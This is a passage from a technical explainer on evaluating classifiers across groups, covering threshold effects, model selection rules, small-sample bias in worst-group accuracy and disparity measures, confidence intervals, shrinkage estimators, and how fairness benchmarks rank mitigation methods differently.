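The threshold accounts for less of the difference on Waterbirds, where scaling by class raised the standard model's worst-group accuracy from 76.3% to 81.6%, less than half the way to group DRO's 88.0%. This is probably because a model that relies on backgrounds does badly on one group in each class, so favouring one class helps one of these groups and harms the other. Scaling by cluster, which can treat backgrounds differently, reached 89.3%.

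All of these results require group labels to choose the factors, though a small number may be enough. With 1% of the CelebA validation set (about 200 images), scaling by class still averaged 79.2%, although results varied widely between runs.

### Robust coverage

Since one model can produce many pairs of average and worst-group accuracy, Seo and Han propose scoring the whole trade-off. For each level of average accuracy, they find the highest worst-group accuracy that scaling can reach while keeping average accuracy at or above that level. Their score, robust coverage, is the area under the resulting curve.

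In the opening example, suppose that the two thresholds were the only ones available and that worst-group accuracy is the lower of the two rates. Any requirement for average accuracy up to 87.7% allows a worst-group accuracy of 85%. Requirements between 87.7% and 94.2% allow 60%, and stricter ones cannot be met. Robust coverage is therefore

0.877 × 85% + 0.065 × 60% = 78.4%.

Both thresholds belong to the same model, so it gets one score instead of two.

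On CelebA, a standard model with class scaling has a coverage of 83.0%, compared with 77.3% for JTT and 74.1% for LfF. The standard model matches group DRO's coverage of 87.3%, reaching 87.6%, when it uses separate scaling factors for men and women and a second network predicts the sex of the person in each photograph.

Coverage also distinguishes methods with similar worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, discarding images until all groups were equally small gave 86.5% worst-group accuracy, and reweighting the groups gave 86.1%. But discarding 95% of the training images cut average accuracy to 87.3%, compared with 95.1% for reweighting. After class scaling, coverage was 80.6% for discarding and 83.7% for reweighting.

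The area gives equal weight to every level of average accuracy, including levels that no developer would accept. In the worked example, 95% of the score comes from the lower threshold. The curve is more useful than the area to someone who knows how much average accuracy they can give up.

### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

*Change is Hard*, which shaped much of the later debate, compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. The researchers trained more than 10,000 models. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the best on validation data and repeated the training with three random seeds.

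They sorted the datasets by the main way in which training and test data differed:

- **Spurious correlation:** the kind of shift in Waterbirds.
- **Class imbalance:** some labels are rare in training.
- **Attribute imbalance:** some attribute values are rare in training.
- **Attribute generalisation:** some attribute values appear only in testing.

The methods consistently improved worst-group accuracy over standard training for spurious correlations and class imbalance, but improved it little for attribute imbalance and not at all for attribute generalisation.

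To find the source of the gains, the researchers trained the network's features and its final layer separately, balancing the data for one or the other. These are the changes in worst-group accuracy, in points, compared with standard training:

| Part trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Class imbalance | Attribute imbalance | Attribute generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | +8.1 | +11.9 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
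| Features | −0.3 | −0.2 | +1.1 | −0.4 |

Nearly all the progress therefore came from the layer that turns features into decisions. Retraining that layer can change how much each feature counts as well as move the threshold, but it cannot add features that the network never learned.

### When worst-group accuracy and precision conflict

*Change is Hard* also reports several measures for every method, so readers can look for the threshold effect in real data. AUC measures only ranking, so it does not depend on the threshold. If worst-group accuracy rises and AUC does not, the most likely reason is a different operating point.

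| Dataset and method | Worst-group accuracy | AUC | Worst-class precision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital notes, standard training | 18.7% | 85.3% | 63.1% | 91.1% |
| Hospital notes, group DRO | 72.6% | 85.0% | 25.7% | 76.1% |
| CelebA, standard training | 62.6% | 98.4% | 76.4% | 95.1% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 89.0% | 98.1% | 61.5% | 91.4% |
| CheXpert X-rays, standard training | 50.2% | 84.8% | 37.6% | 86.9% |
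| CheXpert X-rays, group DRO | 74.5% | 86.0% | 28.3% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds, standard training | 69.1% | 91.0% | 60.7% | 84.1% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 78.6% | 95.5% | 70.9% | 88.8% |

Worst-class precision is the lowest precision across classes, not groups. The table shows the models with the highest worst-group accuracy on the test set itself, so its figures are best cases.

The pattern is clearest in the hospital notes, where the task is to predict which patients will die from notes taken in their first 48 hours in hospital. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 54 points but ranked patients no better than standard training did. Three in four of its predictions of death were wrong, compared with just over one in three under standard training. A hospital could have got much the same result by lowering the standard model's threshold for predicting death.

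The researchers plotted worst-group accuracy against other measures for representative datasets and found a strong negative correlation with worst-class precision. Calibration error rose with worst-group accuracy, as expected given that rebalancing distorts scores. Balanced accuracy and accuracy averaged equally over the groups also rose with it. The researchers called the trade-off with precision fundamental and concluded that worst-group accuracy should not be the only measure, especially in medical diagnosis.

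Worst-group accuracy and worst-class precision don't conflict on every dataset, so "fundamental" is too strong a word for the conflict. On Waterbirds, group DRO improved worst-group accuracy, AUC, precision and overall accuracy together. Across the 19 methods in the paper's Waterbirds results, the correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-class precision is about +0.8. Both measures can improve when a method makes better use of the features, but they conflict when the method mainly labels more cases as positive.

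The paper's summary table is less reliable than its tables for individual datasets. For standard training with known attributes, the summary lists worst-group accuracies of 83.1% on the hospital notes and 50.1% on a combined X-ray dataset, but the individual tables give 18.7% and 0.0%. The summary's averages over all 12 datasets are therefore unreliable for ranking methods.

### Choosing which model to keep

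Developers try different settings and save versions during training, which produces many candidate models. These candidates differ in their operating points as well as their features, so a rule for selecting among them can amount to an implicit choice of threshold.

Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, measured how much the model selection rule matters. They tested seven methods on four datasets, trying 50 random hyperparameter settings per method and running each setting five times. They kept the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. Averaged over the datasets, test worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for standard training, 78.8% for cutting all groups to the size of the smallest, and 80.5% for group DRO.

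Selecting by average validation accuracy instead lowered these figures by 15.6, 10.4 and 14.9 points. On average, these drops were about twice the seven-point difference between standard training and group DRO. Standard training with the better selection rule (73.5%) beat group DRO with the worse one (65.6%). Youbi Idrissi and colleagues concluded that group labels matter more for selecting a model than for training it.

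Such labels are often unavailable, so *Change is Hard* tested rules for choosing a model without them. It applied each rule to the validation results recorded during training and compared the chosen model with the one that had the highest worst-group accuracy on the test set. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost on average.

| Rule for choosing the model | Loss, six representative datasets | Loss, all 12 datasets |
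|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | **1.8** | **2.4** |
| Highest balanced accuracy | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Smallest difference between class accuracies | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Highest worst-class F1 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Highest AUC | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 | 10.2 |
| Lowest calibration error | – | 17.9 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Worst-class accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any one class, so computing it requires only class labels, which every validation set already has.

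Selecting models by overall accuracy greatly reduced worst-group accuracy where one class was rare. The loss was 30.9 points on CheXpert and 19.9 on the hospital notes, but only 1.9 on a set of cat and dog photographs with nearly equal classes. With few positives, a model that misses most of them can still have the highest overall accuracy. AUC avoids this bias but doesn't distinguish good operating points from bad ones, which may be why selecting by AUC also did poorly.

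Worst-class accuracy is a useful substitute for worst-group accuracy in model selection because the worst-served group often belongs to the worst-served class. But a class's accuracy can be much higher than that of its worst group. In CelebA's training data, 94% of the people with blond hair are women, so a model can recognise the class well and still miss most blond men. Selecting models by worst-class accuracy lost 5.0 points of worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

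The third row applies the accuracy gap to classes instead of groups. It lost 27.2 points on NICO++, a dataset with 60 classes, which its average obscures. Worst-class accuracy lost only 5.3 points on the same dataset. The difference is probably because a model can have a small gap even when its accuracy is poor.

### What later work confirmed and changed

Later studies agree that selecting a model without group information is risky. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) explains why this can undo a method's benefits. If some settings make the method behave like standard training, those settings usually give the highest validation accuracy, so the developer picks them. The paper defines a "price of unawareness" as the best worst-group accuracy among all candidates divided by the worst-group accuracy of the candidate with the highest validation accuracy. For the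 two operating points in the opening example, this ratio would be 85 / 60, or about 1.4.

*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) found the same conflict. Compared with continuing training, selection without group labels raised average accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 12.6 points, with a wide interval of 3.7 to 21.6 points for the loss. The paper concludes that anyone aiming for worst-group accuracy needs group labels or a justified substitute.

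Model selection can use groups that the model infers in place of the true groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) computes worst-group accuracy over inferred groups in validation data and stops its procedure when this accuracy falls more than 1.96 standard errors below its previous best. The margin keeps small random drops from ending the procedure early. On one dataset, worst-group accuracy on the inferred groups became worse at ranking the candidate models, but the chosen model still reached 93.7% worst-group accuracy on the true groups.

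Even with true group labels, choosing the model with the highest worst-group accuracy does not always give the best worst-group accuracy at test time. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) tested image datasets with varying numbers of groups. When group diversity was greater, choosing by average accuracy over the three worst groups gave better worst-group accuracy at test time than choosing by the single worst group. In one of the most diverse settings, even choosing by overall accuracy worked slightly better than choosing by the single worst group. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found in simulations that tuning for the worst group's loss helped with 26,000 training points but could hurt with 260, because the estimate was too noisy.

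Other work questions whether averages across benchmarks mean much. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, reanalysed the results from *Change is Hard* and found that datasets often disagreed about which methods were best. They proposed three conditions for a useful test of methods against spurious correlations:

- Standard training does much worse on some groups than on others.
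- Different methods get different worst-group accuracies.
- The benchmark agrees most with others in which the spurious correlation causes a similar amount of difficulty.

They measured that difficulty by comparing how well a group-reweighted model and a standard model predict the worst group's labels. ImageNetBG, which tests whether models depend on image backgrounds, failed all three conditions, and MultiNLI failed the third. An average that includes such datasets partly measures something other than resistance to spurious correlations.

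### Comparing methods on equal terms

A worst-group accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how the model was trained and selected. For standard training on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues reported 41.1%, and Seo and Han reported 34.5%. *Change is Hard* gives 57.6% without group labels, and Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reached 79.7% by using them for tuning and early stopping. The networks and training schedules also differed, so selection does not explain the whole range. A new method that scores 75% on CelebA would beat the first three baselines by more than 17 points but fall almost 5 points below the fourth.

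A fair comparison applies one selection rule to every method, including standard training, and gives each the same tuning budget. *Rank2Replace* (2026) describes a protocol of this kind. Each method has its own search space, which is fixed across experiments, and the candidates in each comparison share a set of random seeds. The protocol selects every model by the sum of balanced accuracy and F1 averaged over the classes, computed on validation data, and doesn't use test results for selection.

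Methods also need the same access to group labels for a fair comparison. JTT has usually relied on group labels for model selection, although developers often describe it as working without them because its training doesn't use them. DFR (deep feature reweighting) goes further and retrains its final layer on a group-balanced validation set. In *Change is Hard*, DFR's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 90.4% when group labels were available throughout and 73.7% when they were not. Group DRO's fell from 89.0% to 68.3%. The selection rule also changed between these settings, so the drops combine the effects of training and selection. If a table mixes the two settings, differences in accuracy may reflect access to labels more than the methods themselves.

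Finally, a comparison of methods has to account for their thresholds. Suppose a new method has a true positive rate of 85% and a true negative rate of 88% at its default threshold, while the standard model from the opening example has rates of 60% and 98% at its own. The new method seems to lead by 25 points in worst-group accuracy, but the lead may disappear if the evaluator sets both thresholds by the same rule on validation data. The evaluator can choose a rule that suits the application, such as a false positive rate of at most 12%, and report worst-group accuracy and precision at the resulting thresholds. If the application is unknown, a curve of worst-group accuracy against average accuracy shows whether one method is better throughout or only at some operating points.

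## Estimating the worst group and the gap from a finite test set

Even with the threshold and selection rule fixed, each group's measured accuracy depends partly on chance because the number of test cases is limited. The resulting errors average out to zero for a single group but not for the minimum or the gap, so on average the measured worst-group accuracy is too low and the measured accuracy gap is too high.

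### Ten groups with no difference between them

Suppose a model is 80% accurate for each of ten groups, and the test set has 100 cases from each. The standard error of each group's measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. On average, the measured worst-group accuracy will be about 74% and the highest group accuracy about 86%, a gap of about 12 points even though the true gap is zero.

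The lowest measured group accuracy is, on average, below the true worst-group accuracy. The measured accuracy of the truly worst group is correct on average, but the minimum is sometimes lower because another group had an unlucky sample, and it can never be higher. For the same reason, the highest measured accuracy is too high on average, so the measured gap is too large on average by the sum of the two errors.

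Dividing the same test set into more groups makes both errors larger. The table shows this for 1,000 test cases, assuming a true accuracy of 80% in every group.

| Groups | Cases per group | Standard error | Expected worst-group accuracy | Expected accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1.8 points | 79% | 2 points |
| 5 | 200 | 2.8 points | 77% | 7 points |
| 10 | 100 | 4.0 points | 74% | 12 points |
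| 20 | 50 | 5.7 points | 69% | 21 points |
| 40 | 25 | 8.0 points | 62% | 34 points |

When one group's true accuracy is far below the rest, the measured minimum is about right on average, but the measured gap is still too large. If one of ten groups has a true accuracy of 60% and the other nine have 80%, the 60% group nearly always scores lowest, so the measured minimum averages about 60%. The measured gap averages about 26 points instead of 20, because the maximum comes from whichever of the other nine groups scores highest by chance.

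This error can therefore reverse a comparison between models. Suppose one model is 80% accurate for all ten groups, and a second is 75% accurate for one group and 95% accurate for the other nine. The first model's true worst-group accuracy is five points higher, but with 100 test cases per group, its measured minimum averages 74%, against 75% for the second.

### Correcting a measure of spread

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways to summarise differences in performance between groups:

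- the highest value minus the lowest
- the highest divided by the lowest
- the largest distance of any group from the mean
- the average distance from the mean
- the variance
- the generalised entropy index, a measure of inequality from economics

All six measures overstated the true differences between groups in simulations that divided 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups. The error grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore seem more unequal across 40 languages than across 15 age groups even if its true performance varied equally across both.

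For the variance, the size of the error is known exactly:

expected variance of the measured accuracies = variance of the true accuracies + average squared standard error.

The correction follows directly:

1. For each group, calculate the accuracy Y and its squared standard error, Y × (1 − Y) / n.
2. Calculate the variance of the accuracies across groups.
3. Subtract the average squared standard error.
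4. If the result is negative, report zero.

In the example of ten equal groups, the measured accuracies have an expected variance of 16 squared percentage points. The average squared standard error is also about 16, so subtracting it leaves an estimate of about zero for the variance of the true accuracies.

Evaluators often estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which resamples each group's test cases with replacement and recalculates the measure each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. This interval is misleading here because chance has already spread the measured accuracies apart, and resampling adds a second round of noise. In the ten-group example, the variance from noise nearly doubles, from 16 to about 32 squared points. The average gap in the bootstrap samples is about 17 points, further from zero than the original 12.

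Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both rounds of noise. For each bootstrap sample, with Y* as the resampled accuracy, the amount to subtract is the average over groups of

2 × Y* × (1 − Y*) / n − Y* × (1 − Y*) / n².

This "double correction" was tested on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups, with each simulation repeated 1,000 times. A 95% interval should contain the true variance in about 95% of the repetitions.

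| Simulated groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal size, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal size, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal size, unequal performance | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal size, unequal performance | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The correction also changed the conclusion on real data. For a model that predicts income from census records, uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rate across race and across age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The smallest of the eight age groups made up only 0.1% of the test set, about 15 people.

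The corrected variance measures how much performance differs between groups overall. It does not correct worst-group accuracy or the accuracy gap, and it cannot identify the worst-served group.

### When there are dozens of groups

*Stylized Meta-Album* shows how worst-group accuracy changes as the number of groups grows. Its images combine a subject, such as a bird species, with an artistic or natural style, and each pairing is a group. Two subjects and two styles give four groups, and eight of each give 64. In training, each subject appears mostly in one style.

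When models were tuned by worst-group accuracy on validation data, going from four groups to 64 lowered worst-group accuracy on the test set for five of six datasets. It fell from 54.3% to 4.3% on textures and from 78.6% to 59.5% on plants, but stayed at 84.2% on birds. Noise explains only part of these drops, because the models also had to distinguish eight subjects instead of two, and a larger set of groups is more likely to include a truly difficult one.

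In the paper's formula for the effect of noise alone, the expected minimum is the mean accuracy minus the standard deviation times √(2 × ln(number of groups)). This approximation overstates the drop when there are few groups. For ten groups with a standard error of 4 points, it gives an expected minimum of 71% instead of 74%.

Noise also affects tuning, because a developer may choose settings whose worst-group accuracy is high only by chance. Averaging the accuracies of the three worst groups reduces this noise. With ten equal groups of 100 cases, the standard deviation between test samples is about 2.3 points for the minimum and about 1.7 points for the average of the three lowest. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test set for each way of choosing settings, with 64 groups.

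| Dataset | Chosen by overall accuracy | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by three worst groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 19.8% | 21.5% | **22.7%** |
| Birds | 85.3% | 84.2% | **94.2%** |
| Dogs | 31.2% | **34.9%** | 34.3% |
| Plants | 64.3% | 59.5% | **66.9%** |
| Aerial scenes | 56.9% | 55.5% | **59.1%** |
| Textures | 5.4% | 4.3% | **6.6%** |

Using the three worst groups improved results by four points on average, but much of that gain came from birds, and the differences for aircraft and dogs are within the margin of error. With 16 groups, it helped on three datasets and hurt on three. The experiment used only one training method, which cuts every group to the size of the smallest. Averaging several groups is therefore a reasonable rule for tuning when there are dozens of groups, but the evidence is weak when there are fewer.

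### Borrowing strength from other groups

A group's own test cases give an estimate that is correct on average but noisy if the group is small. The average for the whole population is steadier, but wrong for any group that differs from it. Statisticians combine the two by "shrinking" each group's estimate towards the overall figure, by more when the group has less data. In a common version,

estimate = w × group's measured accuracy + (1 − w) × overall accuracy,

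where w = variance of true accuracy between groups / (that variance + the group's squared standard error).

Suppose true group accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points around an overall 80%, and two groups each have a measured accuracy of 60%. The group with 16 cases has a standard error of about 10 points, so the weight w on its measured accuracy is 0.2 and its estimated accuracy is 76%. The group with 400 cases has a standard error of about 2 points, so w is 0.86 and its estimated accuracy is 63%.

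Structured regression uses more specific similarities between groups. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) predict each group's performance from its race, age and gender, from other facts such as its average number of hospital visits, and from a separate term for each combination of attributes. A penalty pulls all these effects towards zero. With no penalty, the method returns each group's own measured performance, and with a very large one it gives every group the same figure. They use cross-validation to choose a penalty in between.

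One test of structured regression used a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. In this test, 73,988 admissions not used in training served as the whole population, and test sets of 5,000 were repeatedly drawn from them so that each estimate could be compared with the true value. Structured regression was substantially more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Much of the gain in accuracy comes from shrinkage itself, since two simpler shrinkage methods gave similarly accurate estimates.

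*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) also combines effects for each attribute and each combination of attributes. It sets the strength of each effect using a formula that estimates the method's error without held-out data. The method needs only each group's average and size, so organisations that use the same model can pool results without sharing individual records.

SureMap was tested on an income model trained on Californians and evaluated separately in 50 other states and territories. With a tenth of the data, it roughly halved the average error of the group estimates in a typical state or territory, compared with using each group's own average, and it did worse in only two of the 50. On a speech-recognition task, it cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5. When it used data from only one organisation, it improved the estimates most for small groups.

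Both methods reduce noise but add some bias. Khodak and colleagues warn that SureMap's estimates are biased towards smaller disparities, which could make a model look fairer than it is. In the shrinkage example, a group of 16 whose true accuracy is 60% would get an estimate of 76% on average. These methods reduce the typical estimation error across groups, but they can hide the one badly served group that worst-group accuracy is meant to reveal.

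Later work adds predictions for unlabelled cases. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) estimate each group's accuracy from automatic predictions of whether each answer is correct, then correct the estimate using human or other reliable grades on a random sample. If an AI judge rates 85% of a group's answers correct but overestimates accuracy by five percentage points in the graded sample, the corrected estimate is 80%. The method then shrinks the estimates as before.

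In tests on language-model benchmarks and user-rated conversations, this method gave more accurate estimates than treating each category separately, and its intervals contained the true value about as often as intended. But the sample must be random. When Kawano and colleagues sampled user-rejected responses at about twice the normal rate and ignored this in the analysis, adding more labels did not remove the bias.

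### Minimum-size rules

Many evaluators leave out small groups. The retinal-imaging benchmark in *FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) skips comparisons in which a demographic group has fewer than ten cases, and requires at least five for groups defined by image quality. Tomar's audit of census predictions dropped groups with fewer than 25 people. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) requires at least 100 records per group, and for error rates also at least 30 positives and 30 negatives.

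Setting a minimum group size makes the worst-group estimate less noisy by excluding the smallest groups, but a low minimum still leaves a lot of noise. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 12.6 percentage points with ten cases and 8 points with 25. For other measures, the number of people in a group can also be a poor guide to how noisy the estimate is, since a group of 100 with a base rate of 10% has only ten positives from which to estimate recall. Even under the strict rule in *Same Model, Different People*, one comparison of true positive rates by race used 43 hospital visits by 38 patients in one group and 31 visits by 24 patients in the other.

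Setting a minimum group size leaves the smallest groups unchecked. In the diabetes test set that Herlihy and colleagues describe, a ten-case minimum would remove 8 of the 32 combinations of race, age and gender, and a 25-case minimum would remove nearly half. Worst-group accuracy is then no longer a lower limit on accuracy for the omitted groups. Raising the minimum also never lowers worst-group accuracy or widens the gap, so an evaluator can improve a model's results by excluding more groups.

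Small groups are hard to judge under any rule. If overall accuracy is 80%, accuracy on a group of ten is significantly lower at the usual one-sided 5% level only if the model gets five or fewer right. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates similar limits for the share of a group that receives a negative prediction, so an auditor can see in advance which disparities a test could detect in a group of a given size.

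*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) added a 15-point disparity to simulated subgroups. Its test detected the disparity in about 9% of runs with five cases and 95% of runs with 120. The paper recommends treating a group that fails the test as unresolved, not as fairly served, and then collecting more data, combining related groups or examining how the system makes its decisions.

Smaller disparities take far more data to detect. If accuracy is 80% in one group and 75% in another, an evaluator needs about 1,100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the simulations in *KAISEN*, detecting a five-point equalised odds gap required between 8,000 and 12,000 people per group. The median group in its clinical audit had 308 people, and the smallest intersectional group had 30.

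### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate from a small sample is. The Wilson interval works well for proportions because it gives reasonable results even with few cases or accuracy near 100%. For 80 correct out of 100, the 95% interval is 71% to 87%. For 8 out of 10 it is 49% to 94%, and for 5 out of 5 it is 57% to 100%. The simplest textbook formula would give the last group an interval of zero width. Other measures also need care in small groups. For AUC, the evaluation toolkit *meval* (2025) switches to a different method in groups of 50 or fewer.

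An evaluator who computes an interval for each group and then picks out the worst group needs more than 95% confidence in each interval. With ten groups, there is a 40% chance that at least one 95% interval misses its group's true accuracy. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error among the groups, so each of the ten gets a 99.5% interval. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) applies this correction when it tests each subgroup against everyone outside it.

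Corrected intervals also give limits for the two summary measures:

- Worst-group accuracy lies between the smallest lower limit and the smallest upper limit.
- The accuracy gap is at most the largest upper limit minus the smallest lower limit. It is at least the largest lower limit minus the smallest upper limit, or zero if that is negative.

In the ten-group example, suppose the lowest measured accuracy is 74% and the highest is 86%. The corrected Wilson intervals for those groups are 60% to 84% and 74% to 93%. Worst-group accuracy is therefore between 60% and 84%, and the gap is between zero and 33 points. These limits are cautious, but they correctly allow for all groups having the same accuracy.

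Intervals also indicate which audit results are fragile. *Same Model, Different People* examined whether changes in how a computer carries out a model's arithmetic could alter pass-or-fail fairness results. Six of the 17 results whose interval contained the pass mark changed, while none of the other 43 did.

All these calculations assume that cases are independent. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed a speech recognition study with 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. Treating the recordings as independent gave strong evidence that race and gender interacted. After they averaged each speaker's recordings, the intervals were considerably wider and the evidence for an interaction disappeared, but the separate effects of race and gender remained.

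### Paired comparisons between models

Two models tested on the same people tend to find the same cases hard, so an evaluator should compare them case by case. Suppose the old model is right about 80 of a group's 100 members and the new one about 86. If only the new model is right in eight cases and only the old one in two, the standard error of the six-point difference is

√(8 + 2 − 6²/100) / 100 = 3.1 points.

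Treating the two models' results as separate samples would give a standard error of 5.3 points. The 95% interval is about 0 to 12 points with pairing and −4 to 16 without it. Restrepo and colleagues also pair results in their bootstrap, matching each image's results under both models before resampling the images.

Pairing, which means testing both models on the same cases, is simplest for a group named in advance. If the evaluator instead compares the models' lowest group accuracies, the worst group may differ between models, and these estimates may be too low by different amounts. Even with pairing, the comparison between the 80% model and the 75/95 model would favour the wrong one on average.

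### Choosing the worst group on one sample and measuring it on another

An evaluator can avoid the downward bias from picking a group that scored low by chance by using half the test set to find the group with the lowest accuracy and the other half to measure that group's accuracy. If ten groups each have a true accuracy of 80%, the second measurement averages 80% whichever group is picked. For the 75/95 model it averages about 75%, so on average that model correctly gets the lower worst-group estimate.

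Splitting the test set makes the estimate less precise. Halving a group from 100 cases to 50 raises its standard error from 4 points to 5.7. The group that scores lowest on the first half may also not be the true worst, which makes the estimate too high on average. If nine groups have a true accuracy of 80% and one has 75%, the worst group is correctly identified from 50 cases per group only about a third of the time, and the accuracy measured on the second half averages about 78%. Since the minimum on the full test set is too low on average and the split-sample figure is too high, reporting both shows how much the result depends on how the worst group is selected.

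A fresh sample matters most when a developer tries to fix the worst group. If a group with a true accuracy of 80% is selected because it scored 74% by chance, its accuracy on new data will average 80% even if the developer changes nothing. An intervention with no effect will then seem to have gained six points. Reusing the old data causes a different problem. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) describes how, in estimates of how treatments affect different groups, a correction fitted to one sample appears to remove more bias on that sample than it really does. The paper recommends measuring the remaining bias on independent data. For worst-group accuracy, this means testing both the old and the new model on a fresh sample from the selected group.

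## How the choice of measure changes which mitigation method looks best

Researchers usually recommend a mitigation method because it did well on a benchmark, so the recommendation depends on the measure the benchmark uses. In one large benchmark of image classifiers, the method that ranked second of 13 on equalised odds ranked 12th on worst-group performance. Many of the differences between methods could be due to chance, but some reversals on single datasets are too large for chance to explain.

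### Fourteen methods on seven image datasets

Tan and colleagues scored standard training and 13 other methods on five measures. Four of their seven datasets contain photographs of people, two contain images of skin lesions, and the last is Waterbirds. Each dataset has two groups, defined by an attribute such as sex, age or skin tone. Earlier studies often fixed the optimiser and learning rate for every method, which favours methods that suit those settings. Tan and colleagues instead gave each method 100 to 200 tuning trials per dataset. They then used their no-harm rule to choose among the results, and averaged five training runs.

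The benchmark uses AUC instead of accuracy for the two skin-lesion datasets because few of the lesions are malignant. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%. Worst-group AUC is the lowest AUC within any group. An equalised odds score of 100 means that the groups' accuracies match within each class.

The measures conflict most clearly on HAM10000, a set of close-up skin photographs. The task is to recognise malignant lesions, and the groups are younger and older patients, divided at age 60.

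| Method | Overall AUC | Worst-group AUC | AUC gap | Equalised odds score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88.4% | 84.7% | 4.1 points | 86.8 |
| Bias Mimicking | **89.5%** | **86.5%** | **3.0 points** | 85.7 |
| Group DRO | 87.7% | 84.0% | 5.0 points | 90.9 |
| OxonFair | 88.5% | 83.8% | 5.5 points | 99.3 |
| GapReg | 85.0% | 82.6% | 3.1 points | 98.2 |
| MCDP | 83.0% | 80.3% | 3.1 points | **99.5** |

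Bias Mimicking samples the training images so that malignancy and age are unrelated. It is the best of all 14 methods on the first three measures, but its equalised odds score is below both figures the benchmark gives for standard training (86.8 in the main table and 88.2 in the appendix). MCDP, which penalises differences between the groups' score distributions, has the highest equalised odds score and the lowest worst-group AUC of all the methods.

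MCDP's loss of 4.4 points in worst-group AUC is almost four times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Bias Mimicking's gain of 1.8 points is less than two standard errors, so chance could explain it.

The published standard deviations suggest that MCDP achieved its equalised odds score in an unhelpful way. Its five runs averaged 99.52, with a standard deviation of 0.95. Because no score can exceed 100, the largest standard deviation possible with that average is 0.96, which requires four scores of 100 and one of 97.6. The actual scores were probably close to these. MCDP's scores for demographic parity (equal shares of each group labelled positive) fit the same pattern, as do both of GapReg's scores.

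In four of the five runs, the model apparently treated younger and older patients exactly alike, both overall and among malignant and benign lesions separately. It most likely gave everyone the same prediction, presumably "benign", and so detected no cancers. An AUC of 83% does not rule this out, because a model can rank malignant lesions above benign ones while scoring all of them below the threshold.

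OxonFair adjusts a model's decisions after training, so it kept nearly the same AUC as standard training while raising the equalised odds score to 99.3. Its demographic parity score is also 99.3, which raises a similar doubt. A model that satisfies equalised odds flags two groups at rates that differ by

difference in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

If malignancy is much more common in older patients, this difference can be close to zero only when the model flags malignant and benign lesions about equally often.

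### No single winner

GapReg adds a penalty for a chosen disparity to the training loss. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise wavy hair and the groups are men and women, it has the smallest accuracy gap and the highest equalised odds score of the 14 methods. Compared with standard training, it narrowed the gap from 6.8 points to 5.9 and raised the equalised odds score from 81.9 to 93.9. But it ranks ninth on worst-group accuracy, which fell from 83.8% to 83.2%, and accuracy for the other group fell from 90.5% to 89.1%.

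The best method changes with the measure on most of the other datasets too. This table leaves out UTKFace because its worst-group figures differ between the benchmark's two tables.

| Dataset | Best worst-group accuracy or AUC | Smallest gap | Best equalised odds score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | RandAugment | GapReg | GapReg |
| FairFace | RandAugment | Group DRO | MCDP |
| Facet | LAFTR | LAFTR | GapReg |
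| HAM10000 | Bias Mimicking | Bias Mimicking | MCDP |
| Fitzpatrick17k | MCDP | GapReg | OxonFair |
| Waterbirds | OxonFair | FSCL | DFR |

RandAugment trains on randomly altered copies of the images, such as rotated ones, without using group labels. LAFTR trains the network so that an adversary cannot infer a person's group from its internal features. FSCL trains the network to represent images of the same class similarly, whichever group they come from. No method is best on both worst-group performance and equalised odds on any of the six datasets.

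Average ranks show how large the reversals are. Thirteen of the methods can handle all six datasets (OxonFair cannot handle FairFace, which has seven classes), so a rank of 1 is the best possible and 13 the worst. These are the averages for seven of them:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy or AUC | Gap | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | **3.3** | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| FSCL | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
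| Bias Mimicking | 6.0 | 6.2 | 9.5 |
| Standard training | 6.3 | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| Group DRO | 6.3 | **3.7** | 9.5 |
| MCDP | 7.3 | 7.1 | **2.7** |
| GapReg | 9.5 | 5.3 | 3.3 |

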